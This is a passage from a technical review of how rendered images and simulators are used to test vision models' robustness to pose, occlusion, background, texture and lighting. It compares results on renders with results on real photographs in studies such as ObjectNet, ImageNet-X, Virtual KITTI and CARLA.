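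OASIC paints over occluders so that they don't distract the classifier. It compares each patch of a test image with patches from clear photographs of cars and treats unfamiliar regions as occluders, so it needs no examples of smoke or leaves. It paints these regions grey, estimates how much of the image they cover, and uses that estimate to choose one of several classifiers, each fine-tuned with grey masks up to a different maximum size.

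The researchers measured the area under the curve of accuracy against occlusion, here without dividing by the starting accuracy. OASIC scored 23.7 points higher than a classifier fine-tuned on clear images and 18.5 points higher than one fine-tuned on images with vegetation. Painting the occluder grey and choosing a suitable classifier each contributed to the gain.

OASIC finds occluders less reliably when they cover most of the image. Gijzen and colleagues score detection on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. For rubble, the score fell from 94.4 with 20 percent of the image covered to 58.4 with 80 percent covered. For vegetation, it fell from 95.6 to 66.8. When so little of the car is visible, the method has few familiar patches to contrast with the occluder. The occluders in the test were pasted cut-outs without shadows, and a real bush that shades the car behind it may be harder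 to separate from the car.

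## Statistical controls for the effect of rendering itself

A rendered bush casts a realistic shadow on the car behind it, but all three are artificial. If a classifier misses the car, the cause may be the leaves blocking it, the rendered look or both. Researchers who have only renders try to separate these causes by choosing which images to count, or by first training the model on renders to make their look familiar.

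### Low baselines

ConvNext-T's accuracy falls from 82.1 percent on ImageNet photographs to 24.7 percent on the kitchen scenes of Ruiz and colleagues, partly because objects in those scenes are turned, shrunken and half-hidden, and partly because of the scoring. The objects stand on a dining table, and "dining table" is an ImageNet label, so a network that correctly names the table is marked wrong. With top-five scoring, ConvNext-T reaches 46.7 percent. In scenes with full-size objects, the largest ConvNext and Swin networks reached top-five accuracies of 93.8 and 90.5 percent, so the rendered look alone may reduce large networks' accuracy only slightly.

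Individual objects can have much lower baselines. The classifier that Leclerc and colleagues tested recognised their mug in only 13.4 percent of easy renders, so a pose test on it could find a robustness gap of at most 13.4 points. The classifier recognised other objects more often in renders than in photographs, including the drill (63.3 against 40.0 percent) and the banana (96.8 against 82.0 percent). Subtracting a fixed number of points for rendering would overcorrect for some objects and undercorrect for others.

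Newer models have the same problem. *What's in Common?* (2025), which tests whether multimodal models can identify what different scenes have in common, found that synthetic images were generally harder than photographs. The researchers suggest domain shift as one possible reason, but the synthetic scenes also had less common backgrounds, such as green marble, and odd proportions, such as a rubber duck the size of a remote control.

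### Counting only conserved predictions

To control for the effect of rendering, Ruiz and colleagues ignore every object that a network fails to recognise under good conditions. Their Naturalistic Variation Object Dataset, built with ThreeDWorld, has 272,000 images of 92 object models, such as hammers, pillows and bananas, in one kitchen under 27 lighting conditions. For each combination of object and lighting, they turned the object in steps of 15 degrees, circled it with the camera, raised the camera from the object's level to directly overhead, shrank the object to a fifth of its size, and slid an occluder across the view. The occluders were a stone bookend, a red die and a green L-shaped block.

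For each kind of change, they chose a reference setting in which objects are easy to recognise, such as a camera elevation of 45 degrees. If θ is the changed value, their measure is in essence

conserved share(θ) = scenes recognised both in the reference setting and at θ / scenes recognised in the reference setting

If a network recognises 60 of 100 objects in the reference setting and 45 of those 60 after a rotation, the conserved share is 45/60, or 75 percent. The other 40 objects are excluded, whether the network missed them because of the rendering or because the 3D model was odd. Ruiz and colleagues also dropped two classes, iPods and paintbrushes, that all the networks recognised very poorly. They count an object as recognised if its label is among the network's top five, because the scene also contains a dining table.

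They used the measure to compare ConvNext with Swin. Each row of the table pairs two networks of almost equal size, and "22k" marks networks pretrained on ImageNet-22k, a larger set of photographs. The last two columns give top-five accuracy on the whole rendered dataset, before any selection.

| Size | ConvNext, photographs | Swin, photographs | ConvNext, renders (top five) | Swin, renders (top five) |
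|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 82.1% | 81.2% | 46.7% | 41.1% |
| Small | 83.1% | 83.2% | 50.0% | 42.9% |
| Base | 83.8% | 83.5% | 50.2% | 45.2% |
| Base, 22k | 85.8% | 85.2% | 58.9% | 56.6% |
| Large, 22k | 86.6% | 86.3% | 67.6% | 61.4% |

ConvNext did better than Swin on the renders at every size, although the two were nearly level on photographs. It also kept a larger share of its correct answers under most changes of pose. When the camera looked straight down, the largest ConvNext kept about 73 percent of its correct answers, the best result of any network, and every ConvNext beat its Swin counterpart. ConvNext's lead was larger when the camera circled the object than when the object turned in front of a fixed camera. Some of the lightings include a bright window behind the object, so circling also changes the light, and Ruiz and colleagues suggest that ConvNext copes better with changes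 of light too. When the object was shrunk, ConvNext was far ahead in three of the five pairs and about level in the other two.

Occlusion was the exception. Both designs lost correct answers in much the same way as the occluder slid across, but when it hid the most, every Swin network kept a larger share of them than its ConvNext counterpart. Swin's lower accuracy on the whole dataset therefore does not mean that it handles hidden objects worse. Its lead is small, though, and the supplementary material is inconsistent about a later version, Swin V2. Ruiz and colleagues report that Swin V2 reacts to occlusion almost exactly as Swin does, yet they also describe it as less robust to occlusion than ConvNext. One of these statements may be a mistake.

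### Why the selection does not remove the gap

Ruiz and colleagues state that their approach sets aside the difference between renders and photographs. It removes objects that rendering alone made unrecognisable, but rendering may also have made the objects that remain in the count harder to recognise.

Suppose a classifier has a margin of 4 for a photograph of an upright mug. Rendering lowers the margin by 2.5, and turning the mug lowers it by 2.

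| | Upright | Turned |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 4 | 2 |
| Render | 1.5 | −0.5 |

The upright render has a positive margin, so the mug passes the selection. The classifier then fails to recognise the turned render, and the measure counts this as a failure caused by pose, even though the classifier would have recognised a photograph of the turned mug.

Suppose rendering lowers every object's margin by 2.5 and turning the object lowers it by a further 2. Let m be an object's margin in an upright photograph. The classifier recognises the upright render if m is above 2.5 and the turned render if m is above 4.5, so the measure counts every object in between as a pose failure. In photographs, turning an object causes an error only if m is below 2, and the measure excludes those objects because the classifier doesn't recognise their upright renders. Every failure it counts is therefore an artefact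 of rendering, and it misses all the real pose failures. In practice the reductions differ between objects, so the counted failures and the real ones would overlap.

Rendering can also hide failures. Suppose a plain render raises the margin by 1.5, as may happen with an object like the drill, and turning the object lowers it by 2. If the photograph's margin is 1, the turned render has a margin of 0.5 and passes, but the classifier would miss the turned object in a photograph, where the margin would be −1.

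These errors can bias comparisons between networks. Suppose two networks have the same margin on photographs and lose the same amount when an object turns, but rendering lowers the first network's margin by 2.5 and the second's by only 1. For the mug above, the second network keeps a margin of 1 on the turned render and looks more robust to pose, although the two are equally robust on photographs. ConvNext did better on the renders overall, so some of its lead on pose and size may come from this bias. The same bias would have worked against Swin under occlusion, so Swin's small lead there is more credible.

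However, another bias may have favoured Swin, because each network is scored only on the objects it recognised in the reference setting. Suppose network A recognises eight of ten objects in that setting and six of those after the change, while network B recognises only the four easiest and keeps all four. B's conserved share is 100 percent and A's is 75 percent, even though A still recognises B's four objects and two more. Scoring both networks only on objects that both recognised at first would remove this bias.

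The same renders are better used to report the change in the margin. In the mug example, turning the mug lowers the margin by 2 on both the renders and the photographs, so the change measured on the renders is correct. But this works only if the effects of rendering and turning are additive. If glaze that looks slightly wrong from the front looks very wrong from below, the effects are not additive, and this cannot be detected from the renders alone.

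A stricter selection also helps. *Progress and limitations of deep networks to recognize objects in unusual poses* (Abbas and Deny, 2022) rendered 17 objects on three backgrounds each, choosing only objects that a ResNet-50 recognised in more than 90 percent of images taken within 10 degrees of upright. An object still recognised after small turns and changes of background probably doesn't have a thin margin. All 38 networks tested still lost accuracy in unusual poses, by 14.5 to 45.5 points and 29.5 on average. Since the selection used only ResNet-50, some of the other networks may have had thinner margins on the same renders. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024), four of five networks recognised all 51 upright objects and the fifth missed one. With a baseline this high, selection would exclude almost nothing, but even a perfect score doesn't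 show how large the margins are.

Relative results may also hold when the absolute ones are far off. In the robot tests of *YUBI-Real2Sim* (2026), the policy that did better in simulation also did better on the real robot in 8 of 9 pairwise comparisons, although the simulated success rates were off by 31 points on average.

### Training on renders first

Researchers can raise the baseline by training a model further on renders instead of discarding objects. A linear evaluation corrects the model's consistent mistakes on renders, but it cannot restore information that the frozen features lack. Fine-tuning can also change the features, but the test then evaluates a different model from the original.

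Ibrahim and colleagues tested CLIP both ways and also without any training on renders. The table gives its accuracy in the canonical setting and how much of that accuracy remained when one factor changed.

| Training on renders | Canonical accuracy | Pose | Size | Background | Light colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 53% | 61% | 78% | 94% |
| Linear evaluation | 72.2% | 41% | 73% | 65% | 96% |
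| Fine-tuning | 81.9% | 38% | 80% | 80% | 98% |

Fine-tuning on renders raised CLIP's canonical accuracy from 30 to 82 percent, but CLIP then kept a smaller share of its accuracy when the pose changed. This suggests that unfamiliarity with renders did not cause most of the pose errors. The training images showed only upright objects, so CLIP probably learned to recognise rendered chairs by features that disappear when a chair tips over. When object size changed, CLIP lost 39 percent of its accuracy before fine-tuning and 20 percent after, which suggests that thin margins on unfamiliar images had caused part of the loss.

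Dividing by canonical accuracy can make a weak model look more robust than it is. *Linking average- and worst-case perturbation robustness via class selectivity and dimensionality* (2020) describes this floor effect in networks tested on corrupted photographs. A network that does little better than chance on clean images has little accuracy to lose, so its ratio is high. With Ibrahim and colleagues' 54 classes, chance accuracy is about 1.9 percent. After linear evaluation, MAE kept 35 percent of its low canonical accuracy when the pose changed, but subtracting chance from both accuracies lowers this to 29 percent. For CLIP, the same correction lowers it only from 41 to 40 percent.

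Ruiz and colleagues also fine-tuned all their networks for 30 passes through images of the objects in their canonical pose and bright light. ConvNext still handled turned objects better than Swin, so unfamiliarity with rendered images is less likely to explain its whole lead. But some of the small ConvNext networks collapsed when the object faced directly away from the camera. Ruiz and colleagues suspect that the fine-tuning had overfitted these networks to the canonical view.

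Fine-tuning on renders is more informative when it doesn't help. In one test from *PUG*, vision-language models saw one animal and chose between a caption that put it on the left and one that put it on the right. All ten models scored between 46.7 and 52.0 percent, where guessing gives 50. Both captions name the same animal and background, so trouble recognising a rendered elephant can hardly explain the result. The researchers then fine-tuned a CLIP model on about 250,000 captioned renders, and its score rose only from 49.8 to 50.8 percent. If the rendered look had caused the low scores, that much training on renders should have brought a larger gain.

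### Failures and shortcuts

Controls like these can show that a pose failure is not just an effect of rendering. They cannot show that the model relies on a shortcut, because its training data may have included too few turned mugs. To test for a shortcut, researchers can change the suspected cue while keeping the object the same, and check whether the answer follows the cue. In tests by Leclerc and colleagues, the answers followed both the animal skins and the liquid in the mug.

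The rendered look is a weak explanation for a classifier labeling a mug in zebra skin a "zebra", because a thin margin between classes makes errors more likely but does not explain why the label is "zebra". Researchers can count how often the classifier gives that label to the same renders with a zebra skin, with the original glaze and with an unusual pattern that belongs to no class. If only the zebra skin produces the label, the texture must have caused it.

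Ruiz and colleagues also counted the share of all predictions, right or wrong, that stayed the same when an occluder appeared. ConvNext changed its answers more often than Swin, and some of its wrong answers became correct. They conclude that nearby objects influence ConvNext more than Swin. An occluder doesn't reveal any more of the object behind it, so the improvement must have come from something else in the picture. But the die or the bookend may have covered something that had misled the network, such as part of the table. Placing the die beside the object, where it covers neither the object nor the misleading part of the scene, would separate the two explanations.

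A model trained on renders can also pick up shortcuts from the way researchers made them. The benchmark in *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?* (2026) has 500 groups of scenes, each with one correct image and ten that break a physical rule, for example with a floating object or a missing shadow. Different errors need different props. Scenes with wrong reflections have a reflective back wall, so a model could learn to associate the wall with the error. The researchers therefore compare each faulty image with a correct render made for the same kind of error. They also test models on shapes, materials and lighting combinations that were absent from training, and they report results separately for each way of producing an error. The separate results would show if a model spotted only the shadows transferred from a render with a different lamp position.

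## Checks against photographs of real objects

Controls that use only renders cannot show whether a classifier that fails to recognise a rendered mug would also fail on a real one. Researchers can check by testing the classifier on a photograph of a real mug in the same pose. They can also edit photographs, label what varies in them, or control how people take them, and then compare the results with those from renders.

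### Re-creating rendered scenes in a studio

Leclerc and colleagues set up a small studio and built a 3D copy of it, matching the copy's shapes and materials to reference pictures and lighting it with a panorama. They gathered real objects with matching 3D models, some from the YCB set and some that they bought and scanned. They varied each object's position and orientation in the virtual studio and ran their ResNet-18 on the renders. For each object they picked five renders that the classifier had labelled correctly and five that it had mislabelled.

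To re-create a render, the researchers placed the real object roughly where it belonged and opened a phone app they had written for this. The app laid a translucent copy of the render, or only its outlines, over the live camera picture. They adjusted the object until the two lined up, then took the photograph. In 85 percent of cases, the classifier was either right on both the render and the photograph or wrong on both.

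The even split between successes and failures makes this figure easier to interpret. Suppose the photographs had nothing to do with the renders, and the classifier labelled a share p of the photographs correctly. A share p of the photographs would then agree with the successful renders and a share 1 − p with the failed ones:

expected agreement = ½ × p + ½ × (1 − p) = ½

Because the renders are split evenly between those the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong, agreement by chance is 50 percent, however easy or hard the photographs are. Without the even split, it could be much higher. For example, if the classifier were right on 90 percent of renders and 90 percent of photographs, unrelated outcomes would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), so 85 percent agreement would be barely above chance. With the split, 85 percent is 70 percent of the way from chance to perfect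 agreement.

The result is better evidence about the failures that renders reveal than about those they miss. Suppose the classifier fails on 100 of 1,000 renders, and 85 percent of both the failures and the successes hold in photographs. Then 85 of the 100 failures are real, but 135 of the 900 successes would be failures in photographs, so the renders would have revealed only 85 of 220 real failures. Earlier checks provide even less evidence about missed failures, because Alcorn and colleagues started from photographs that their network had mislabelled, and Dong and colleagues filmed objects only from viewpoints that the search had picked as bad.

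The bowl, the mug and the sandal gave more reliable results than metallic objects such as the hammer and the drill. Scans capture metal badly, so Leclerc and colleagues suggest that modelling materials more carefully might improve the agreement between renders and photographs. But with ten photographs per object, a single photograph shifts an object's score by 10 points, and a hammer differs from a bowl in more than its material. Leclerc and colleagues note that confirming their explanation would take a larger study.

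They tested one classifier on a few objects in one room, and conditions were favourable because they had built the virtual room to match the real one. They also varied only position and orientation, so the check supports their findings on pose better than those on panoramas, animal skins or the contents of a mug. The mug result would be easy to check, since they ran the liquid experiment in the same virtual studio. They would only have to fill the real mug with water, milk and coffee and photograph it from the same viewpoints.

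### Photographs with assigned poses and rooms

Matching photographs to renders one by one is slow. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) instead had thousands of workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, photograph objects in their own homes under instructions that controlled the scene. A program assigned each photograph one of four rooms (kitchen, living room, bedroom or washroom), one of three camera angles and one of 50 rotations spread over a sphere. The worker's phone showed an animated box with labelled faces, such as the front and top of a chair, and the worker turned the object to match it. Workers saw no example photographs, because examples might have led them to choose typical-looking objects. They could match the rotation to within about 20 degrees.

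The 5,982 workers sent in 95,824 images, and the researchers kept 50,000. Many of the rejected images were photographs of a screen showing the object. The program drew the settings at random, so an upside-down chair was as likely to be in the bedroom as in the kitchen. This removes much of the link between pose and background found in ordinary photo collections. The control is looser than in a renderer, because each worker had a different chair and no two photographs differ in only one factor. Some objects do not balance in every position, so the actual rotations were less evenly distributed than the assigned ones.

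ObjectNet has 313 classes of household objects, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. On these shared classes, six networks, from AlexNet to one published in 2018, scored 40 to 45 percentage points lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. ResNet-152, a larger version of ResNet-50, labelled 29 percent of the ObjectNet photographs correctly.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to the three controlled factors. For each class, they ranked the rooms by accuracy, then averaged the results at each rank over all classes. They did the same for rotation and viewpoint. The best setting beat the worst by 15 points for background, 20 for rotation and 15 for viewpoint. Ranking within each class makes sense because the best room for a toaster may be the worst for a toothbrush, but it also makes chance differences in accuracy look like effects of the setting.

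A shared class has about 164 photographs, or 41 per room. If a classifier recognised 29 percent of them regardless of the room, its measured accuracy in each room would have a standard error of about 7 points. The best of the four rooms would then beat the worst by roughly 15 points on average by chance, which is as large as the reported effect. For the three viewpoints, chance would produce about 10 of the 15 points. Classes with very high or very low accuracy have smaller standard errors, which lowers these estimates somewhat. The same bias affects the claim that accuracy mostly returns to ImageNet levels when only the better settings count. Ranking the rooms on half of the photographs and measuring accuracy on the other half would remove it.

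Barbu and colleagues also retrained the last layer of ResNet-152 on some of the ObjectNet photographs. Its accuracy on the shared classes rose to 39 percent with eight photographs per class and to 50 percent with 64. On 11 other datasets, eight images per class had added about 37 points. They conclude that the controls make the photographs difficult, rather than some peculiarity of the pictures. The small gain suggests that the frozen features separate these objects poorly, but cluttered pictures could cause this as well as unusual poses.

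Clutter explains part of the drop. ImageNet photographs usually show one main object, while ObjectNet photographs often show several. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the target object in all 18,574 photographs of the shared classes and gave six networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points over his own results on the full photographs. For bananas, it rose from 26.9 to 70.3 percent. His results on the full photographs were lower than those of Barbu and colleagues, whose code he did not have, so the gain over their published figures was only 10 to 15 points, roughly a quarter to a third of the original drop. He estimates that even if the boxes added 30 points to the published figures, accuracy would still be at least 15 points lower than on ImageNet.

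Borji's fuller analysis, *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021), again concludes that the networks do far worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. *Big Transfer (BiT)* (2019), which presents a family of large pretrained networks, reports a solid improvement with the same boxes.

Cropping removes the other objects and also enlarges the target once the crop is scaled to the network's input size, so Borji's gain could come from the larger target as much as from the removal of clutter. A researcher with a renderer could delete the neighbouring objects without changing the target's size. Some of the remaining gap also comes from problems in the dataset. Borji found photographs with wrong labels, classes that are easily confused, such as a padlock and a combination lock, and objects that he considered extremely difficult for people to recognise.

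### Swapping the background of a photograph

Researchers can make exact counterparts of photographs by editing them. In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) cut objects out of ImageNet photographs and pasted them onto the backgrounds of others. They used nine broad classes, such as dog, fish and vehicle, with 450 test images each. In one version, the new background comes from a photograph of the same class, and in another it comes from a random class. A further version shows only a background, with the object's area filled in. The table gives the accuracy of three networks trained on ImageNet.

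| Test images | MobileNetV3 | EfficientNet-B0 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 91.0% | 95.6% | 96.2% |
| Background from the same class | 69.7% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Background from a random class | 56.1% | 67.8% | 76.3% |
| Background only | 15.7% | 11.9% | 17.8% |

ResNet-50 loses about 20 points of accuracy between the first and third rows, but it loses 13.9 of these even when the new background suits the object. Rough edges and mismatched light from cutting and pasting probably account for much of that loss. Xiao and colleagues therefore count only the difference between the second and third rows as the effect of the background, which is 6.0 points for ResNet-50 and 13.6 for MobileNetV3. The same control would help in rendered tests. A researcher could place an elephant in several settings where elephants are common before moving it to the museum, to see how much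 accuracy varies when the setting is not misleading.

Backgrounds contain enough information for a network to learn them as a shortcut. Networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on backgrounds alone classified 40 to 50 percent of the test images correctly, compared with 11 percent for guessing. Training on images with randomly swapped backgrounds, which removes the correlation between background and class, raised accuracy on images with random backgrounds by 17.3 points but lowered it on the original photographs.

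In another test, for 87.5 percent of the objects, at least one background made the network choose the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst-case figure, so it can't be compared with the 6 to 14 points that networks lose on average. The network was also trained only on photographs of the nine classes, and such networks relied on backgrounds more than those trained on all of ImageNet.

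Plain backgrounds can also distort results, because networks may treat black areas as evidence for a class. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a study of object recognition and semantic distance, pastes each cut-out object onto black, white and random noise with a spectrum like that of natural images. If a network does badly only on black, the background colour is probably the cause, not the object.

### Labelling what varies in ordinary photographs

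ObjectNet and the swapped backgrounds both create unusual images. Youbi Idrissi, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2022), in *ImageNet-X*, studied ImageNet's own test photographs instead. Trained annotators compared each of the 50,000 photographs with three typical ones of the same class, namely those that a ResNet-50 had labelled correctly with the most confidence. They ticked which of sixteen factors differed, such as pose, background, texture or an object in the way, and described the difference in words. Since annotators ticked pose for about 80 percent of the photographs, the researchers used the descriptions to pick one main factor per photograph. They then calculated

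error ratio = error rate on photographs with this factor / error rate on all photographs

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. For a vision transformer with 84 percent accuracy, the ratio was between 2.02 and 2.11 for texture, occlusion and unusual types within a class, such as a rare breed, which means it mislabelled about a third of such photographs. It did better than average when the main difference was pose, brightness or pattern. Across 2,200 models, these strengths and weaknesses varied little with the type of network or training method.

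This differs from the rendered tests, where pose hurt performance most, because the two kinds of test measure different things. In ImageNet-X, "pose" includes an object that merely stands elsewhere in the picture, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that a change of position has little effect. A new pose in these photographs is also usually an ordinary view. Because each photograph is grouped by one main factor, a half-hidden chair in an odd pose may count under occlusion, which leaves the pose group with photographs that are otherwise typical.

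Some groups are small, such as the 80 photographs in which occlusion is the main factor, where an error rate of one third has a standard error of about 5 percentage points. Labelling mistakes may explain part of the pattern, because the original ImageNet labels are least accurate for the factors on which the models do worst.

Changing the colour of the light had little effect in the renders of Ibrahim and colleagues, who suspected that augmentation had made their models robust to it. Youbi Idrissi and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment, in which they trained a ResNet-50 many times and varied only the strength of one kind of augmentation. With stronger random colour changes, the network made relatively fewer mistakes on photographs with unusual colours or brightness but relatively more on those with unusual poses. The improvement on colour and brightness supports the suspicion, although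 ordinary photographs seldom show the saturated light of the rendered tests. The increase in pose errors shows that a training method can reduce one weakness while making another worse, so testing a single factor is not enough to judge it.

### The same scenes rendered and photographed

The most exact pairing of renders and photographs is MPI3D, whose photographs Schott and colleagues used to test unseen factor values. *On the Transfer of Inductive Bias from Simulation to the Real World* (2019) presents it in three versions: simple renders, realistic renders and photographs. For the photographs, a robotic arm in a closed box held 3D-printed objects in front of three cameras. The scenes cover every combination of six colours, six shapes, two sizes, three camera heights, three background colours and 40 positions for each of the arm's two joints:

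6 × 6 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 40 × 40 = 1,036,800 images per version

The researchers had designed the arm and objects on a computer, so they could render the same shapes they had printed. The realistic renders look almost the same as the photographs, with small differences such as a crack in the floor and some of the shading.

Researchers trained 270 variational autoencoders, without labels, on small versions of the images. They scored how cleanly different numbers in each network's code tracked different factors. Scores varied widely, but they were much lower when networks trained on renders had to encode photographs than when the training and test images came from the same version. Networks trained on realistic renders could usually rebuild a photograph's background, camera height and arm position but often got the object wrong. Networks trained on simple renders failed completely. A close visual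 match between renders and photographs therefore did not ensure that what a network learned from one would carry over to the other.

The choice of method carried over better to photographs. The researchers took the method and settings that did best on renders, trained that combination on photographs, and compared it with a random combination. The one picked on realistic renders won 72 percent of the time and the one picked on simple renders 78 percent, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. With only 30 combinations, the difference between 72 and 78 percent may be accidental. A random choice is also easy to beat if a few methods are poor everywhere. Still, the result suggests that renders are more useful for predicting which of several networks will do well than for predicting how well any of them will do.

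These networks were trained without labels and did not name objects, so the experiment does not measure how much a change of pose lowers a classifier's accuracy. A researcher could use the images for that by training a classifier to name the six shapes on images with one colour or camera height, then comparing how much accuracy it loses on the other values in each of the three versions.

### Where renders and photographs agree

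| Factor | Rendered tests | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Pose | Largest loss in Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, 42 to 50 points | Up to 20 points between rotations in ObjectNet, partly chance; fewer errors than average in ImageNet-X |
| Background | 22 to 26 points in the same tests | 6 to 14 points with swapped backgrounds |
| Texture | 90 to 95 percent of correct answers lost with animal skins | About twice the usual error rate in ImageNet-X |
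| Occlusion | Accuracy falls as more is hidden | Also about twice the usual error rate |
| Light | 2 to 3 points for colour in one study, very low scores in another | Bright and dark photographs no harder than average |

Changes in background, texture and occlusion lead to errors on both renders and photographs. The size of the effect differs, partly because the changes are not the same. For example, a texture difference in ImageNet-X may be a shorn sheep, a much milder change than a teapot in zebra skin. The background figures also come from tasks of different difficulty, since choosing among 54 classes is harder than choosing among nine. Kassaw and colleagues likewise found that real and artificial occluders reduce models' performance by different amounts.

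Results from renders and photographs differ mainly on pose, and most of that difference disappears when the photographs cover the same range of poses as the renders. ResNet-152 was right 29 percent of the time on ObjectNet, whose photographs show objects at random rotations. Inception-v3 was right only 3 percent of the time on Alcorn and colleagues' randomly turned renders, but framing may explain much of the gap, since ObjectNet's objects are mostly centred.

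Rendered tests can exaggerate the effect of pose in the same way as ObjectNet's rankings do. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduces a large library of 3D models, shows each object from 12 random directions. It compares how often a model recognises a single view with how often it recognises at least one of the 12, and interprets the difference as overfitting to standard views. But a model that had a 20 percent chance of recognising each view, purely by luck, would recognise at least one of the 12 for 93 percent of objects.

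To measure how far renders misstate the effect of a factor, researchers need the same objects, the same change and the same model in both kinds of image:

error of the rendered test = (accuracy gap on renders) − (accuracy gap on photographs)

The check in the 3DB studio cannot provide this because it used equal numbers of successes and failures, which fixes the accuracy on renders at 50 percent. If renders are plentiful, accuracy is near 50 percent and the photographs show many different objects, about 550 photographs with the factor at its canonical setting and 550 with it changed would be enough for a standard error of 3 points. At the 1.5 minutes per object that ObjectNet's workers needed, taking these photographs would require about 28 hours, though matching each one to a render would take longer.

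## Simulators for driving and robot systems

A classifier that mislabels one photograph starts afresh with the next. A robot that misjudges where a mug stands moves its gripper to the wrong place, and its next camera image shows the mug from there. In a simulator, the renderer g becomes part of a loop:

image now = g(scene now)

movement = policy(image now)

next scene = physics(scene now, movement)

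A small perception error can grow as a robot reaches for a mug, but the robot may also correct it, since a closer view often shows the mug more clearly. Suppose each step carries a 1 percent risk of an error that would ruin the attempt if uncorrected. Over 100 steps, the robot succeeds about 37 percent of the time if it never recovers, and about 90 percent of the time if it recovers from nine errors out of ten. Accuracy on single images does not measure how often the robot recovers, so researchers measure task success, the share of attempts in which a robot picks up the mug or a car reaches its destination.

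*Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) compared two ways to predict which robot policies do best on a real robot. One measures how closely a policy's movements match recorded demonstrations, image by image. The other lets the policy act in a simulator and counts successes. For picking up a can, the correlation with real success was 0.46 for the demonstration measure and 0.98 for simulated success. For four tasks on another robot arm, the demonstration measure correlated negatively with real success. That comparison included only three policies, and the researchers used just 25 demonstrations per robot, but the measure was clearly a poor guide.

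### Cloned driving videos

Tracking cars in a video is an intermediate case, because the tracker does not steer but its mistakes can carry over from one frame to the next. In *Virtual Worlds as Proxy for Multi-Object Tracking Analysis*, Gaidon, Wang and colleagues (2016) built Virtual KITTI by recreating five videos in the Unity game engine. The videos came from KITTI, a collection filmed from a car in Karlsruhe. The researchers took the positions of the other cars from labels based on laser scans, and the camera's path from satellite positioning. They placed trees and buildings by hand and matched the sun to the shadows in the video. Each virtual world took about one person-day to build.

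They ran two trackers, which shared a car detector trained on photographs, on the real videos and the clones. The score was

tracking accuracy = 1 − (missed cars + false alarms + identity swaps) / number of cars

where each term counts over all frames. The DP-MCF tracker scored 81.7 percent on the real videos and 82.2 percent on the clones, and the MDP tracker scored 85.9 and 86.0 percent.

This agreement arises partly because the researchers searched, for each video and its clone, for tracker settings that gave high accuracy on both and a small difference between them. *Virtual KITTI 2* (2020), which presents a newer version of the dataset, repeats the test and reports the result more cautiously, saying that for every pair there are settings that give high and similar accuracy. Choosing the settings on the real videos alone and then running the tracker on the clones would be a stricter test.

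The gap was larger when the trackers were trained on the clones. Gaidon and colleagues trained them on either the five real videos or their clones and tested them on seven other real videos. DP-MCF scored 71.9 percent after training on the real videos and 64.3 percent after training on the clones, while MDP scored 78.1 and 63.7 percent. The cars and their paths were the same in both training sets, so the difference must come from the clones' look, hand-placed scenery or labels.

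The researchers then changed one condition at a time in the clones. The table gives the change in tracking accuracy in percentage points.

| Condition | DP-MCF | MDP |
|---|---|---|
| Camera turned 15° right | −2.9 | −5.9 |
| Camera turned 15° left | −8.1 | −4.5 |
| Morning | −2.8 | −5.1 |
| Sunset | −6.8 | −6.3 |
| Overcast | −2.0 | −4.0 |
| Rain | −7.8 | −12.0 |
| Fog | −45.2 | −57.4 |

In fog, the trackers missed many more cars but raised hardly any more false alarms. Some of those misses are probably unavoidable, because a distant car in thick fog is hard for any viewer to see. KITTI was filmed in mostly sunny weather, so the comparison with real videos does not show whether simulated fog affects a tracker as real fog would. The simulated rain did not include the way drops on the lens bend light. *Virtual KITTI 2* reports that lighting changes had a smaller effect in the new version,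 which suggests that the renderer contributed to the original figures.

### A town the car can drive through

In Virtual KITTI the camera follows a fixed path, but in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator (Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues, 2017), the tested system steers the car. Users can set the car's sensors, the weather and other conditions. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used CARLA to compare a conventional driving system built from separate modules with two neural networks, one that learned by imitating a driver and one by trial and error.

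CARLA runs on Unreal Engine. According to *CARJAN* (2025), a paper on a tool for building traffic scenes, a server renders the scene and simulates the physics while a Python program controls the traffic and environment during the drive. The paper also warns that a small scripting mistake can crash the simulator without a clear message.

Besides success, CARLA records the distance driven, collisions and drifting onto the pavement or the opposite lane. *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* (2017) used one CARLA town for training and another for testing. The towns differ in both street layout and visual style, so a drop in performance between them could come from either difference or both. More recently, *A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (2026) ran its simulations in six CARLA towns.

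CARLA's towns are invented, so researchers cannot repeat a simulated drive on the same street in the real world. They can learn that a system drives worse in CARLA's rain than in its sunshine, but not whether the difference would be as large on a real road.

### Streets reconstructed from footage

Neural rendering could let a simulator reproduce a real street and move the car off the recorded path. The renderer learns a scene from driving footage, as the neural radiance fields in ViewFool learned single objects, and then computes views from new positions. In *Are NeRFs ready for autonomous driving?*, Lindström, Hess and colleagues (2024) tested whether perception models respond to such images as they do to photographs. They trained NeuRAD, a neural renderer for driving scenes, on most of the images from each scene and rendered the viewpoints of the rest, so every test image had a real photograph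 from the same spot.

Lindström and colleagues ran three object detectors and a model that maps lanes and crossings, all trained on real images. Among the detectors, FCOS3D lost more than half of its average precision on the renders, and BEVFormer lost the least. The mapping model lost less than the detectors, which the researchers expected because NeuRAD renders the road better than moving objects. NeuRAD treats every moving object as rigid, which suits cars better than pedestrians.

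A detector can score equally well on renders and photographs while making different mistakes, so the researchers also measured agreement between the two sets of detections. They scored the detections on the renders using those on the photographs as ground truth, then did the reverse and averaged the two scores. Agreement fell as they included more distant objects.

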